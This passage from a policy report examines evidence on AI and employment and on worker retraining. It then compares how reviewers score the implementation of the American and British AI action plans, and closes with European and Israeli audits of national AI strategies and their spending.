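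Findings also depend on the period studied. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND doctoral dissertation, found that occupations more exposed to AI grew faster than others between 2005 and 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only the last year or so of that period. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French treasury, concluded that it is too early to measure AI's total effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of it. Some 7,000 French firms told the Banque de France that they expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais).

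Governments can do something useful before economists settle whether AI is reducing employment. If it is doing so mainly because employers are hiring fewer people, a government that watches for redundancies will miss the effect. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous wage to insure and often hasn't worked long enough to claim unemployment insurance. The benefits proposed in 2016 would therefore do little for the people who currently seem most affected. Canada's work placements suit them better, and would still be worth having if the cause turned out to be interest rates. Work Shift reported that Rachel Lipson, a policy adviser, has argued for a dedicated early-career strategy.

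If fewer beginners enter a field, it could also have fewer experts later. The RAND dissertation describes this risk in medical coding, the work of turning patients' records into standard billing codes. AI now handles many of the simple cases that new coders used to learn on, but hospitals still need experienced coders for the difficult ones.

### What earlier retraining achieved

Retraining usually helps a little. In Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic combined the results of 56 randomised American studies. Offering someone a training place cost about $13,000 and raised their chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year. Governments recovered more than half of the cost through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the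 programmes roughly broke even overall. Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate, but other researchers have found similar results. What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), a British evidence review, found that training had positive but modest effects on adults' pay and employment. Leung and Pei (2023) found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college earned 6% more three to four years later than similar people who had not enrolled.

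A few programmes do much better. Year Up, which combines classes with a paid internship, raised participants' earnings in the seventh year by $8,251, or 30%, according to Abt Global's *APHSA Economic Mobility & Well-Being Conference 2026*. It costs about $28,290 per person, and employers cover 59% of that through payments for their interns (Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*). Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to copy such programmes had often failed. These programmes would be especially hard to expand if AI caused a slump in hiring, because a company that has stopped recruiting beginners has little reason to pay for interns.

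The kind of job that workers threatened by automation move into also matters. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined more than 23 million records from the main federal training programme, covering 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work that was less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Some of their wage gains may have been a natural recovery, because they had joined at a low point in their careers. Apprenticeships and other employer-led schemes had the highest success rate, which supports the American government's emphasis on them. But employers choose their apprentices, who might have done well anyway.

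Counts of courses are far weaker evidence than any of these studies. Britain's million courses may have reached many fewer than a million people, since one person can take several. A short course in using AI may make an accountant faster, but it won't protect the accountant's job if the firm then needs fewer accountants. To find out whether the courses help, the government would have to compare people who took them with similar people who didn't, and see how many in each group were later employed. In 2016, the Executive Office of the President recommended collecting data on trainees' jobs and earnings so that money would go to the programmes that worked.

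### How far $50 million would go

Suppose AI eliminated the jobs of 1% of American workers. With about 160 million people in work, that would be 1.6 million people. Assume also that the Rapid Reskill grants go entirely on training, that everyone displaced gets an equal share and that they have no other source of help. Each would then receive

$50 million ÷ 1.6 million ≈ $31.

That might pay for an online course. If the department instead paid for full training at $13,000 a place, the grants would cover about 3,800 people, or about one in 400 of the 1.6 million. If the training had the average effect that Roodman and Massenkoff found, roughly 80 to 115 more of the 3,800 would be in work than without it. Training all 1.6 million would cost about $21 billion and, with the same effect, get 32,000 to 48,000 more people into work.

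The least realistic assumption is that these workers would get no other help. If the main federal training programme still had its 2016 budget of $3 billion and spent all of it on them, each would get another $1,900 or so, but nothing would be left for the people it normally serves. Even with only 100,000 displaced workers, the grants would come to $500 each, a small fraction of the cost of a training place. Fifty million dollars is far too little to protect a workforce, but it is enough to test several kinds of retraining and measure which works best, which is close to what Roodman and Massenkoff recommended.

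### Preparing for large job losses

The 2016 report has a single paragraph on what to do if AI displaces far more people than earlier technologies did. It suggests that policymakers might explore job creation, new training support, a stronger safety net or other ways to reduce inequality. The report does not put anyone in charge of preparing these measures, estimate their cost or say at what point the government should adopt them.

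They did argue against the popular idea of replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone. In a speech that the report reprints, Furman said that automation would not make most people unemployable, but that workers might lack the skills for the good jobs it created or fail to find them. He said the government should help them into work rather than give up on keeping people employed.

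This is a good argument as long as the economy keeps producing jobs that people do better or more cheaply than machines. But if AI could do most kinds of work, it could do many of the new jobs too, and people might retrain for vacancies that employers then filled with software. Few economists would call that the most likely outcome in the next few years, but governments need contingency plans for cases like this.

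Experts disagree about how much time governments have left to write a plan. Some economists expect only modest effects in the near term, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn of possible large-scale effects within one to five years (GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*). Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted, adaptable measures over sweeping intervention. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, published by the research group Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty does not justify failing to help workers now. A government can follow both pieces of advice by starting with modest measures and drafting larger ones for use only if labour-market figures get much worse.

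The extra weeks of unemployment insurance proposed in 2016 would have depended on conditions in each state. A government could design a similar rule for young people, such as funding extra work placements whenever hiring of under-30s fell at least 20 percentage points further in occupations exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. France would have met that condition in March 2026, when the gap was 20.8 points. The rule would require proof only that young people in those occupations were having unusual trouble finding work, not that AI was responsible.

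Rules for helping workers need reliable statistics, money and offices that can deliver the help. In 2016, fewer than 20 American states had enough unemployment insurance reserves to last through a year of recession. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) treats measurement, analysis and delivery as the foundations for everything else, and proposes that AI companies, including Anthropic, report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would improve official forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, but it has not become law.

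The newest American advice came in early December 2026 from a bipartisan task force convened by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its 19 recommendations cover labour data, education, support for workers and the distribution of AI's economic gains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. The task force wants government, employers and others to design or implement them within 12 to 24 months.

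## Counting what has been done: the American and British plans

Reviewers have measured how much of the main American and British AI plans has been carried out, and their answers range from 7% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from how they counted.

### How to score a plan

A reviewer splits the plan into single actions, writes down what would count as finishing each one, looks for public evidence, and then grades each action. Writing the standard first matters because reviewers who look at the evidence before deciding what "done" means may accept whatever the government did.

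Splitting recommendations into separate actions is difficult. Matt Clifford's recommendation 48 was that the British government appoint AI champions in key industries to help develop plans for adopting AI. This involves two actions, and a government can finish the first long before the second. One action can also be counted twice. Recommendation 46 was to identify some "quick wins" within three months. In its response of January 2025, the UK Government listed five, including a pilot of an online "AI Knowledge Hub" and the appointment of an AI lead for each of its main policy goals. But the hub was already recommendation 45 and the leads were recommendation 31, so one round of appointments could help to complete two recommendations.

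The definition of "done" can matter even more. Clifford recommended AI Growth Zones, areas where data centre developers get better access to power and help with planning permission. By January 2026 the UK Government had designated five zones and reported £28.2 billion of investment in them. A reviewer could call the recommendation complete when ministers have named the zones, when developers have committed money, or when the data centres are running. Ministers listed getting the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

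Once the grades are in, the reviewer can turn them into a score. If a plan has *n* actions, of which *c* are complete, *p* are partly complete and *s* have only started, then

score = (*c* + *a* × *p* + *b* × *s*) ÷ *n*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much credit unfinished work gets. With both at 0, only finished actions count. With both at 1, an action that an agency began last week counts as much as one it finished a year ago. The formula also gives every action the same weight, so appointing an adviser is worth as much as building a supercomputer.

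### Choices that change the score

An output is something an agency produces, and an outcome is the change it was meant to bring about. CAISI's published evaluations of AI models are outputs. The Wilson Center could not find public evidence of how American agencies use them when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. In Britain, Narayan cited AISI's test results when he explained to Parliament how the government was responding to a series of AI incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). That is closer to an outcome, because the tests informed a decision-maker.

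Outcomes matter more than outputs, but they take longer to appear and are harder to attribute to a plan. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argued that progress dashboards record money allocated and reports published but omit the only result that matters, whether Britain's growth is changing (Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*). He is right about the dashboards, but national growth also depends on interest rates, trade and much else, so after one year nobody could tell how much an AI plan had contributed. Reviewers can use intermediate measures, such as how many days a permit takes or how many researchers have received computing time.

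Most actions in a young plan are unfinished, so an assessment of its progress can easily depend on how much credit partial work gets. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives none. In 2023 it recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issue guidance on AI with five elements. By May 2024 OMB had completed most of this work, but GAO kept the recommendation open because OMB had not given agencies a template for their plans.

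When there is no public evidence that an action was carried out, a reviewer can treat it as not done, leave it out of the calculation, or report it separately. Treating it as not done is fair if the action was to publish something, but unfair to a security agency that has good reasons for secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, did not release details of agencies' assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Those details could have helped an attacker.

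The result also depends on who assesses progress. Officials know about work that outsiders can't see, but they have an interest in a high score. They can also believe in good faith that a task is done when an auditor can't confirm it or finds it incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory of AI uses, but did not supply a copy. The Department of Veterans Affairs supplied its inventory, and GAO found that required information was missing.

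Finally, a reviewer has to decide how to count late or reversed actions. The British government's plans for allocating public computing power were due for publication in spring 2025. In July, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament they would be ready by the end of the summer. A simple count of completed actions doesn't distinguish late ones from those done on time. It may also still include actions that a later government has undone, as happened with one of GAO's recommendations.

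### American counts before the 2025 plan

The first systematic count, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (December 2022), covered a 2020 law on AI in government and two executive orders from Trump's first term. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho listed every requirement and looked for public evidence that agencies had met it. They found it for fewer than 40% of the requirements. They also searched more than 200 agencies for plans identifying their powers to regulate AI and for inventories of their AI uses. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had not produced a plan, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory.

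These were legal duties, so the result is worse than the same score would be for recommendations. Some agencies may have complied without announcing it. That is less likely to explain missing inventories, which are meant to be public, although some small agencies may have had no AI to list.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much longer. Stanford HAI split it into 150 requirements and tracked them in a public spreadsheet. After 90 days the White House published a fact sheet listing 29 completed actions, which Stanford HAI matched to 31 of its requirements. Its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checks them against evidence available by 8 February 2024.

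| Result of the check | Due within 90 days | Due later or without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed as complete by the White House | 21 | 10 |
| Verified as fully implemented | 11 | 4 |
| In progress | 8 | 5 |
| Not verified | 2 | 1 |

The team counted a requirement as implemented only if it found evidence outside the fact sheet. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource qualified because it had a website and several partners had announced it. The team could not confirm that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI, because only the fact sheet mentioned it. The team marked a requirement as in progress if an agency had done part of it, if the extent of the work was unclear, or if the duty was a continuing one. For example, the State Department had started a pilot for renewing visas inside the United States, but it also had to keep enough appointments available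 for AI experts, a continuing duty that no agency could finish in 90 days.

The same 21 requirements therefore produce three scores. The White House reported 100%. Stanford HAI's headline figure was 90%, which included eight requirements still in progress. Only 52% were verifiably complete. The score also depends on the denominator. The 15 requirements that the team verified as complete, including some not yet due, made up 10% of the whole order. Judging a government by that figure after three months would be harsh, and it is usually fairer to score only the requirements already due.

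GAO later found that all 13 of the order's requirements it examined had been met. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because GAO examined only requirements on management and staffing that applied across the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so nobody will produce a meaningful final score for all 150 requirements.

GAO's other count looks much worse. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to complete AI inventories and plans that earlier laws and orders already required. GAO reports that, as of July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them (11%). It had the evidence for all four by July 2024, so the agencies implemented no others over the following year.

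The 11% measures the share of known faults that agencies had repaired, which is a poor result after 19 months. It is not their overall rate of compliance, because GAO makes recommendations only where it finds a problem, and the 35 recommendations therefore leave out everything that agencies were already doing properly. In the original audit, 10 of 23 agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

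One of the four successes has since been undone. GAO had recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI guidance, with a timetable. OMB replied that Biden's executive order already contained its tasks and deadlines, and in July 2024 GAO agreed and closed the recommendation. Trump rescinded the order six months later, which ended the roadmap, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented. That is defensible, since OMB had done what GAO asked, but it makes the score misleading as a guide to whether a roadmap exists now.

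In September 2025 GAO published a list of 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effects, taken from five laws, six executive orders and three sets of guidance. A complete score of the rules in force today would need such a list, but GAO described the requirements without testing whether agencies were meeting them.

### The 2025 plan under different rules

The Wilson Center has published the most detailed count of progress on America's AI Action Plan, covering the 13 months from the plan's launch to 27 August 2026. It divided the plan into 103 recommendations. The administration had completed "a public administrative output" for seven, partly implemented 54 and had work in progress on nine. The remaining 33 were not publicly verifiable.

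| Rule | What earns credit | Points out of 103 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Completed outputs only | 7 | 7% |
| Half credit | Completed outputs, plus half a point for partial implementation | 34 | 33% |
| Middling | Completed and partly implemented, equally | 61 | 59% |
| Generous | Everything with verified activity | 70 | 68% |

The Wilson Center described its measurement as strict and concluded that a majority of the recommendations had made progress. It was strict about evidence, giving no credit without public proof, but there is a majority only if partial work counts, as it does under the middling and generous rules.

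None of the four rules is wrong, but they measure different things. The generous score shows how much of the plan officials have taken up, which helps to find neglected recommendations, but it is a poor guide to delivery because a request for comments can count as much as a working programme. The strict score penalises a plan with many projects that take years to build. Half credit seems a sensible compromise, but there is no particular reason to think that the average partly implemented recommendation is half finished.

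A "partial" grade can mean progress on one part of a recommendation and none on another, as one recommendation on computing power shows. Agencies and companies had given more than 600 research teams access to computers and data through the National AI Research Resource. But the plan also included a financial market for buying computing time at short notice or in advance, and the Wilson Center found no such federal market.

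The 33 unverifiable recommendations make the score uncertain. If the Wilson Center graded the other 70 correctly, between seven and 40 of the 103 recommendations (7% to 39%) were complete, and between 59% and 91% were at least partly implemented. The low figures assume that agencies did nothing on the 33, and the high figures assume that they finished them all.

Leaving out the 33 would raise the strict score from 7% to 10% and the middling score from 59% to 87%. This would be misleading, because the 33 are probably not typical of the rest. Some involve security work that agencies may have good reason to keep secret, and work on others may not have started. For example, the Wilson Center found no new arrangement for companies that make synthetic DNA to share information about suspicious customers, and it noted that some work on biosecurity might not be public.

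All these scores measure outputs. Judged by outcomes, the infrastructure part of the plan would score close to zero. Agencies had selected sites for data centres and put some projects on a faster permitting track, but the Wilson Center found no evidence that the plan had led to completed data centres, additional electricity supply or shorter permitting times. On exports, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its new programme but had not publicly named any priority packages.

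The Wilson Center is broadly sympathetic to the plan and blames the slow pace of building mostly on how difficult construction has become in America. It had no obvious reason to undercount completed outputs, which makes its low count more credible. It suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Such a report could reduce the number whose status cannot be verified, if agencies gave evidence and not just a grade.

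### What the British government means by "met"

Britain already has something of this kind, an online dashboard that the UK Government published on 29 January 2026. It tracks each of Clifford's 50 recommendations, which the government calls actions. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the data science team at 10 Downing Street built the dashboard, and that it showed progress at 76%, or 38 of the 50.

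The government described this result in two ways. In the foreword to the accompanying update, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wrote that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The introduction says the government met "our commitments against" 38 of them, and the web page for the update uses nearly the same wording. The difference matters because the government wrote those commitments itself.

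Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that the government had accepted all 50 recommendations. In the published response, however, 47 are marked "agree", two are marked "partially agree", and recommendation 24, on copyright, has neither label.

Many of the commitments are also narrower than the recommendations. Clifford wanted all regulators to be required to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation, but the government promised only to request this of regulators with significant AI activities. He wanted a service to spread successful pilots, and the government promised to "scope the development" of one. In 14 of the 50 responses, the government promised only to explore, consider or scope the idea, sometimes with further details to come. In 20 of the 50, the date in the timeline column is for an update or more details, not for finishing the work.

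Judging the British government only by its promises can understate what it did. Clifford recommended an internal headhunting team to bring elite AI specialists to Britain, and the government said only that it would consider how to achieve this. By January 2026 it had created a team to recruit AI specialists, and it credited the team with helping AISI grow to more than 100 technical staff.

### Five actions from advice to result

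The two readings of "met" can give opposite results for the same action, as these five examples show.

| Clifford's recommendation | Government's commitment, January 2025 | Position in January 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Expand public AI computing at least 20-fold by 2030 | Publish a strategy and start on a facility that at least doubles capacity | Roadmap published; capacity up tenfold in a year | Cambridge expansion was due by spring 2026 |
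| 7: Rapidly identify at least five high-impact public datasets | Explore how to do it; publish details by summer 2025 | "Discovery phase" finished, with five pilot projects | A related health data service was due to start by the end of 2026 |
| 23: Support and grow AISI | Confirm funding, consult on a law, and intend to make AISI a statutory body | £240 million provided; update silent on the law | Government still relied on voluntary standards in late 2026 |
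| 24: Make rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's | A consultation, already launched | Work on reform not begun | Decision delayed, as of June 2026 |
| 48: Appoint industry champions and develop adoption plans | Identify where industry leaders could help | Eight champions in place | Plans published in June 2026 |

The UK Government reported that AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, and that the target for 2030 was 420. (An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations per second.) Since 420 is 20 times 21, ministers seem to have set the target relative to the 2025 figure. A 20-fold expansion from the 2024 figure would have required only 40 exaFLOPs, more than half of which was already in place by 2025. To reach 420 by the end of 2030, capacity has to double about every 14 months for five years.

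Recommendation 2 cannot count as complete until the country has that capacity. The government's more immediate commitments are easier to count as done, because it has published a roadmap, confirmed the next expansion at Cambridge and earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing. The tenfold rise is an improvement, but some of it would probably have happened without Clifford's plan. In its January 2025 response, the government promised researchers access to the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol within months, so that project was well advanced before the plan came out.

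The government promised more for AISI than its adviser, Clifford, had recommended. He wanted ministers to continue to support and expand the institute, and its funding and growth meet that recommendation. But the government had also said it would consult on legislation to address critical risks from the most powerful models, and that it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. The government's January 2026 update mentioned neither. An outside reviewer could therefore call the recommendation met and the government's own commitment only partly met.

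The law firm Lewis Silkin, commenting on the dashboard, wrote that stronger AI legislation had not been among the previous year's commitments. Clifford had not recommended it, but the government's reply had promised a consultation on it. Such a promise can be easy to miss, even for professional readers, when one score covers both documents.

The copyright recommendation shows most clearly how much the count depends on the definition of "met". It concerned text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material. The rules on this affect which works AI companies can copy to train their models. The government responded only that it had launched a consultation, with a timeline of "End of 2024", which had already passed when the response was published in January 2025. If "met" meant only that the government had done what its response said, this action would have counted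 as complete on the day of publication.

However, the dashboard showed that work on reforming the rules had yet to begin, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an article by another law firm. That grade makes sense only if progress is measured against Clifford's recommendation. It is also more honest, because a consultation is not a reform. But it means the official wording about commitments doesn't explain every grade, and the officials may have used different tests for different actions.

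The dataset recommendation shows why the test needs to be specific. Computer Weekly's *UK government's National Data Library works up steam* listed five projects the technology department had run to connect public data, including projects on energy bills, social care and the weather, but these are not the same as five datasets that AI researchers can use. The government's update also named a health data service and a collection of teaching materials. A generous reviewer might therefore call the recommendation met, but would find it hard to say which five datasets the government had chosen.

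The industry champions had been appointed by January 2026, but the first plans came out only on 8 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). By most definitions, that completed the recommendation. But the plans are independent reports with their own recommendations, so completing this action also gave the government new advice to consider.

As of January 2026, only the AISI recommendation of the five was complete as Clifford had worded it. Judged against the government's response, the other four were complete on a fair reading, allowing for late details about the data library, and the AISI recommendation fell short. The share completed is therefore one in five or four in five, depending on the standard. The five are not a random sample, so neither fraction is an estimate for all 50.

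### What the 12 unmet actions leave out of the 76%

The remaining actions are likely to be harder than the first 38. Lewis Silkin found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, observed in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that many of the actions with the most direct practical effect were still in progress. These included spreading pilots across the country and helping small firms adopt AI. The government had done better at founding institutions and planning infrastructure. Its score could therefore rise slowly even if officials work just as hard.

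Some of this work has progressed since January. Kendall put the number of AI courses delivered by April at 1.7 million, up from just over a million in the January update (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). She also said the government would legislate for its AI Growth Lab, a scheme to let companies try out AI products that existing rules hold back. In January the government had reported only a call for evidence. This promise is progress towards the regulatory experiments that Clifford recommended, but it doesn't yet let companies use the lab.

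The list of 50 also covers less and less of what the government is doing. In October 2026 ministers announced a new package that includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Biosecurity was not one of Clifford's 50 recommendations, so this spending can't raise the score much, however useful it turns out to be. The department whose AI Opportunities Unit was meant to report on the plan has also been broken up.

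In June 2026, techUK's *The Industrial Strategy* assessed more than 50 commitments in a related British plan, the Digital and Technologies Sector Plan, which is part of the government's industrial strategy. After one year, it judged 60% implemented, 35% partly implemented and 5% not implemented. A generous count that includes the partly implemented commitments gives 95%. The association drew on government announcements, its members' views and polling. Its members benefit from much of the plan, which may have made it lenient, but they also have reason to complain where delivery fails, and techUK criticised the slow progress on electricity connections and the delay on copyright. These figures cannot confirm the 76%, because they cover a different list of promises.

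### Why the American and British scores don't compare

The figures of 7% for the American plan and 76% for the British plan both come from reviews made about a year after publication, but almost everything else about them differs. They therefore do not show that Britain had carried out ten times as much of its plan.

| | American plan | British plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who marked it | An outside think tank | The government |
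| What it marked | 103 recommendations to agencies | 50 recommendations, apparently judged mainly by the government's commitments |
| What counts as complete | A finished public output | An action "met", with no single clear test |
| Unverifiable work | Reported separately: 33 | No separate total in the update |
| Partial work | Reported separately: 54 | Outside the 38, or included where the commitment was narrow |

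Much of the gap could be due to who did the counting. In early 2024, the White House and Stanford HAI assessed the same 21 American requirements. The White House counted all 21 as complete, while Stanford HAI counted 11. A comparison with Britain would be worthless if it ignored this effect, but it would be wrong to simply halve the British count of 38, because there is no reason to expect exactly the same difference there.

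The narrow British commitments also affect the comparison. If the White House had answered each of the 103 recommendations with a promise to explore it, and then graded those promises, many of the 54 partly implemented items might have counted as met. The generous American score of 68% is closer to the British 76%, but the two are still not comparable, because the American score includes work that has barely started, while the British one excludes at least some actions that are well under way.

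For a fair comparison, the same outside reviewer would have to apply the same tests to similar actions in both countries, and report amounts as well as grades. For example, both governments run a centre that tests frontier models and has published results, so each country would get one point, even though the British centre has about eight times the budget.

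## The record in Europe, Israel, Canada and Asia

Twelve national audit offices used one set of questions to compare countries in a parallel audit that EUROSAI published in March 2026. Most of their governments had some kind of AI plan, but fewer than half of those that answered had a clearly defined AI budget or a way to measure their projects' results.

### How the parallel audit worked

The audit offices came from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland, and Israel's State Comptroller coordinated them. They chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, digital maturity, information security, government projects, human capital and language processing. They then wrote more than 92 questions, and each office collected answers in its own country. The project ran from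 May 2024 to December 2025.

The answers were not always comparable, even though the questions were the same. Several offices can audit local authorities as well as ministries, but parts of the work focused mainly on central government. Switzerland's strategy covers only its federal administration. The countries also used different definitions and measurements, and the coordinators had to sort the open-ended answers into common categories.

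Most questions drew between 6 and 12 answers, and the one on how governments divide their AI budgets drew only five, so a single country can shift a percentage by 8 to 20 points. The percentages also don't always match the text. A chart shows that 58% of the countries, or seven, have a dedicated AI strategy, but the text names only six that have approved one. The seventh appears to be Albania, which was still drafting its strategy. Counts are easier to interpret, and most of those below are calculated from the published percentages.

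| Question | Countries answering yes | Countries answering |
|---|---|---|
| Has the government approved a dedicated AI strategy? | 6 | 12 |
| Is there a clearly defined AI budget? | 5 | 11 |
| Has the government published guidelines on AI? | 5 | 10 |
| Must developers of public-sector AI check it for bias before deployment? | 2 | 9 |
| Has the government surveyed AI use across its sectors? | 5 | 10 |
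| Is there a mechanism to monitor and evaluate AI projects? | 4 | 9 |
| Has AI produced productivity gains? | 7, plus 1 partly | 9 |

Among the six countries without an approved strategy, Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia put their AI goals in broader digital strategies, and Israel runs a separate AI programme. A broad digital strategy can work well, but it makes AI spending harder to trace. In the countries without a defined AI budget, the money is often spread across ministries' ordinary budgets, innovation programmes and EU grants. Even the five governments that broke down their spending used different categories. One put 49% of its money into high-performance computing, while another classed 83% as indirect support for AI, linked to high-performance computing.

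Governments seem to find it easier to assign responsibility for AI rules than to write them. Every country that answered had a body overseeing AI regulation, but only half had published guidelines. Six of eight countries had some guidance on ethical problems such as discrimination, but only two of nine required developers to test for bias before a public body used their system.

The answers on productivity are the least convincing. Seven countries reported gains from AI, but only four had a mechanism to evaluate projects. If the same nine countries answered both questions, at least three of the seven reported gains without having one. Their projects may well save time, but a finance ministry would have little evidence for deciding which to expand.

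### Project lists and working tools in smaller countries

Several of the offices also published audits of their own countries, which give a better idea of how much AI is in use. Estonia's government listed 130 AI solutions in the public sector. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* surveyed public bodies and found only about 30, most of them still in testing. The gap does not mean that 100 projects failed, because only 48 of the 58 organisations answered the survey and experts doubted that many of the listed tools were AI. The list was also two to three years out of date and included tools that their owners had stopped using.

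Part of Estonia's problem is that EU grants cover most of the cost of building an AI tool but usually can't cover its upkeep, so a public body can end up with a working product and no money to maintain it. The government planned to spend €60 million on AI between 2024 and 2026, including €12 million to create AI solutions. The responsible ministry had written no reports on how far it had carried out its AI strategies, the first of which began in 2019.

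Latvia cannot check whether it is meeting its target for public investment in AI. In 2020 its cabinet noted that, under a European Commission plan, this investment should reach €25 million a year by 2029. Latvian auditors later found that institutions had no common way of accounting for AI spending and could not separate it from other investments. The cabinet had also told a ministry to add AI indicators to the national index of digital government by the end of 2020, but the government stopped compiling the index for public institutions in 2022.

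In 2019 Lithuania became the second EU country to write an AI strategy, but its government never adopted it. Public bodies ran AI projects anyway. The national auditors examined 22 of these bodies and found that 18 had not identified or assessed the risks and none had carried out an impact assessment. In North Macedonia, which has no AI strategy, a state innovation fund supported 48 projects with AI elements between 2018 and 2023, worth a total of €6.1 million. None is in use in the public sector, but many may never have been meant for government, since the fund backed work in fields as varied as aircraft and veterinary services.

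### France: money announced and money spent

France has had a national AI strategy since March 2018, and the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, has examined it twice. Its April 2023 report covered the research and higher education parts of the first phase. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) covered the whole strategy.

| | First phase, 2018–2022 | Second phase, 2023–2025 |
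|---|---|---|
| Public money announced | €1,527 million | €1,545 million |
| Public money eventually allocated | €1.3 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Share used | No reliable record | 35% by 30 June 2025 |

The first phase of France's strategy focused mainly on research, which received €554.6 million in commitments, up from the €445 million initially planned. The auditors found that France had carried out most of the planned research measures, including a network of AI institutes, but they could not show that the strategy had strengthened the country's position. France ranked 10th of 47 countries by number of AI publications, about the same as before. The auditors cautioned that research takes years to show results, so a flat ranking in 2023 was weak evidence of failure.

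They were more critical of how the government managed the strategy. Officials designed performance measures but did not use them, and they published no annual progress report. The government distributed more than 80% of the research money through short-term calls for projects, which made it hard for universities to plan doctoral programmes. It then launched the second phase without evaluating the first.

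In that second phase, €776 million, about half of the announced public money, was for skills and training. Yet in 2025 the Cour des comptes found that France was still behind in adapting its courses to AI. One reason is that ministers changed the plan, which they had announced in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They later moved money into generative AI and cut the total by about a third. The change was probably sensible, although it would count as a failure to deliver against the original plan. At the start of 2023 only one French company was working on generative AI systems of this type, and within months there were about a dozen.

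The court also credited the second phase with progress in research and noted that the number of French AI start-ups had doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000. Investment in AI rose in many countries over those years, so some of this growth would have happened without the strategy. But the court called the results in public administration "very disappointing". Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), writing for three government inspectorates, estimated that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI on their own initiative and without rules.

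Official spending totals are more favourable. In February 2025, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) put investment in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The French Sénat put the cost of the strategy at €2.4 billion, the sum of the court's two allocations. But if agencies had used only 35% of the second allocation by mid-2025, they had spent at most about €1.7 billion by then, assuming they spent all of the first. The government's €2.5 billion may also include research outside the strategy.

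*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, by the member of parliament Valentin, contrasts the court's findings with the €109 billion of AI investment that the government had announced. That figure consists mainly of private investment promised for the coming years, so it is a poor measure of whether the state has carried out its own plan.

In 2023 the auditors asked for a single budget document covering all AI policy, so that Parliament could track the spending. In 2025 they still described the governance as complex, and they recommended creating a general secretariat by the end of that year to oversee AI policy.

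### Israel: years of advice and an unfinished plan

Israel commissioned advice early and followed little of it. In 2018 the prime minister asked for a national plan, and hundreds of experts volunteered on it for about two years. Their report, published in September 2020, proposed spending 10 billion shekels, but the government never discussed it. That December a second committee, known as Telem, recommended a programme roughly half that size. The government approved about 1 billion shekels, a fifth of Telem's figure, in two phases.

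Israel then spent much of the money late or not at all. The State Comptroller examined the first phase, from 2021 to 2023, in a report that EUROSAI published in summary.

| Part of the first phase | Approved (NIS million) | Committed by the end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language tools | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Human capital | 62 | 34 | 55% |
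| Whole phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even these shares overstate what was spent, because they count signed agreements, and tens of millions of shekels had not yet been paid out. The defence ministry's research directorate signed a NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Without that contract, the share for language tools falls to 56% and the share for the whole phase to 33%. The second phase also started late. The government approved it in February 2023, but the responsible agencies did not sign an agreement to carry it out until September 2024.

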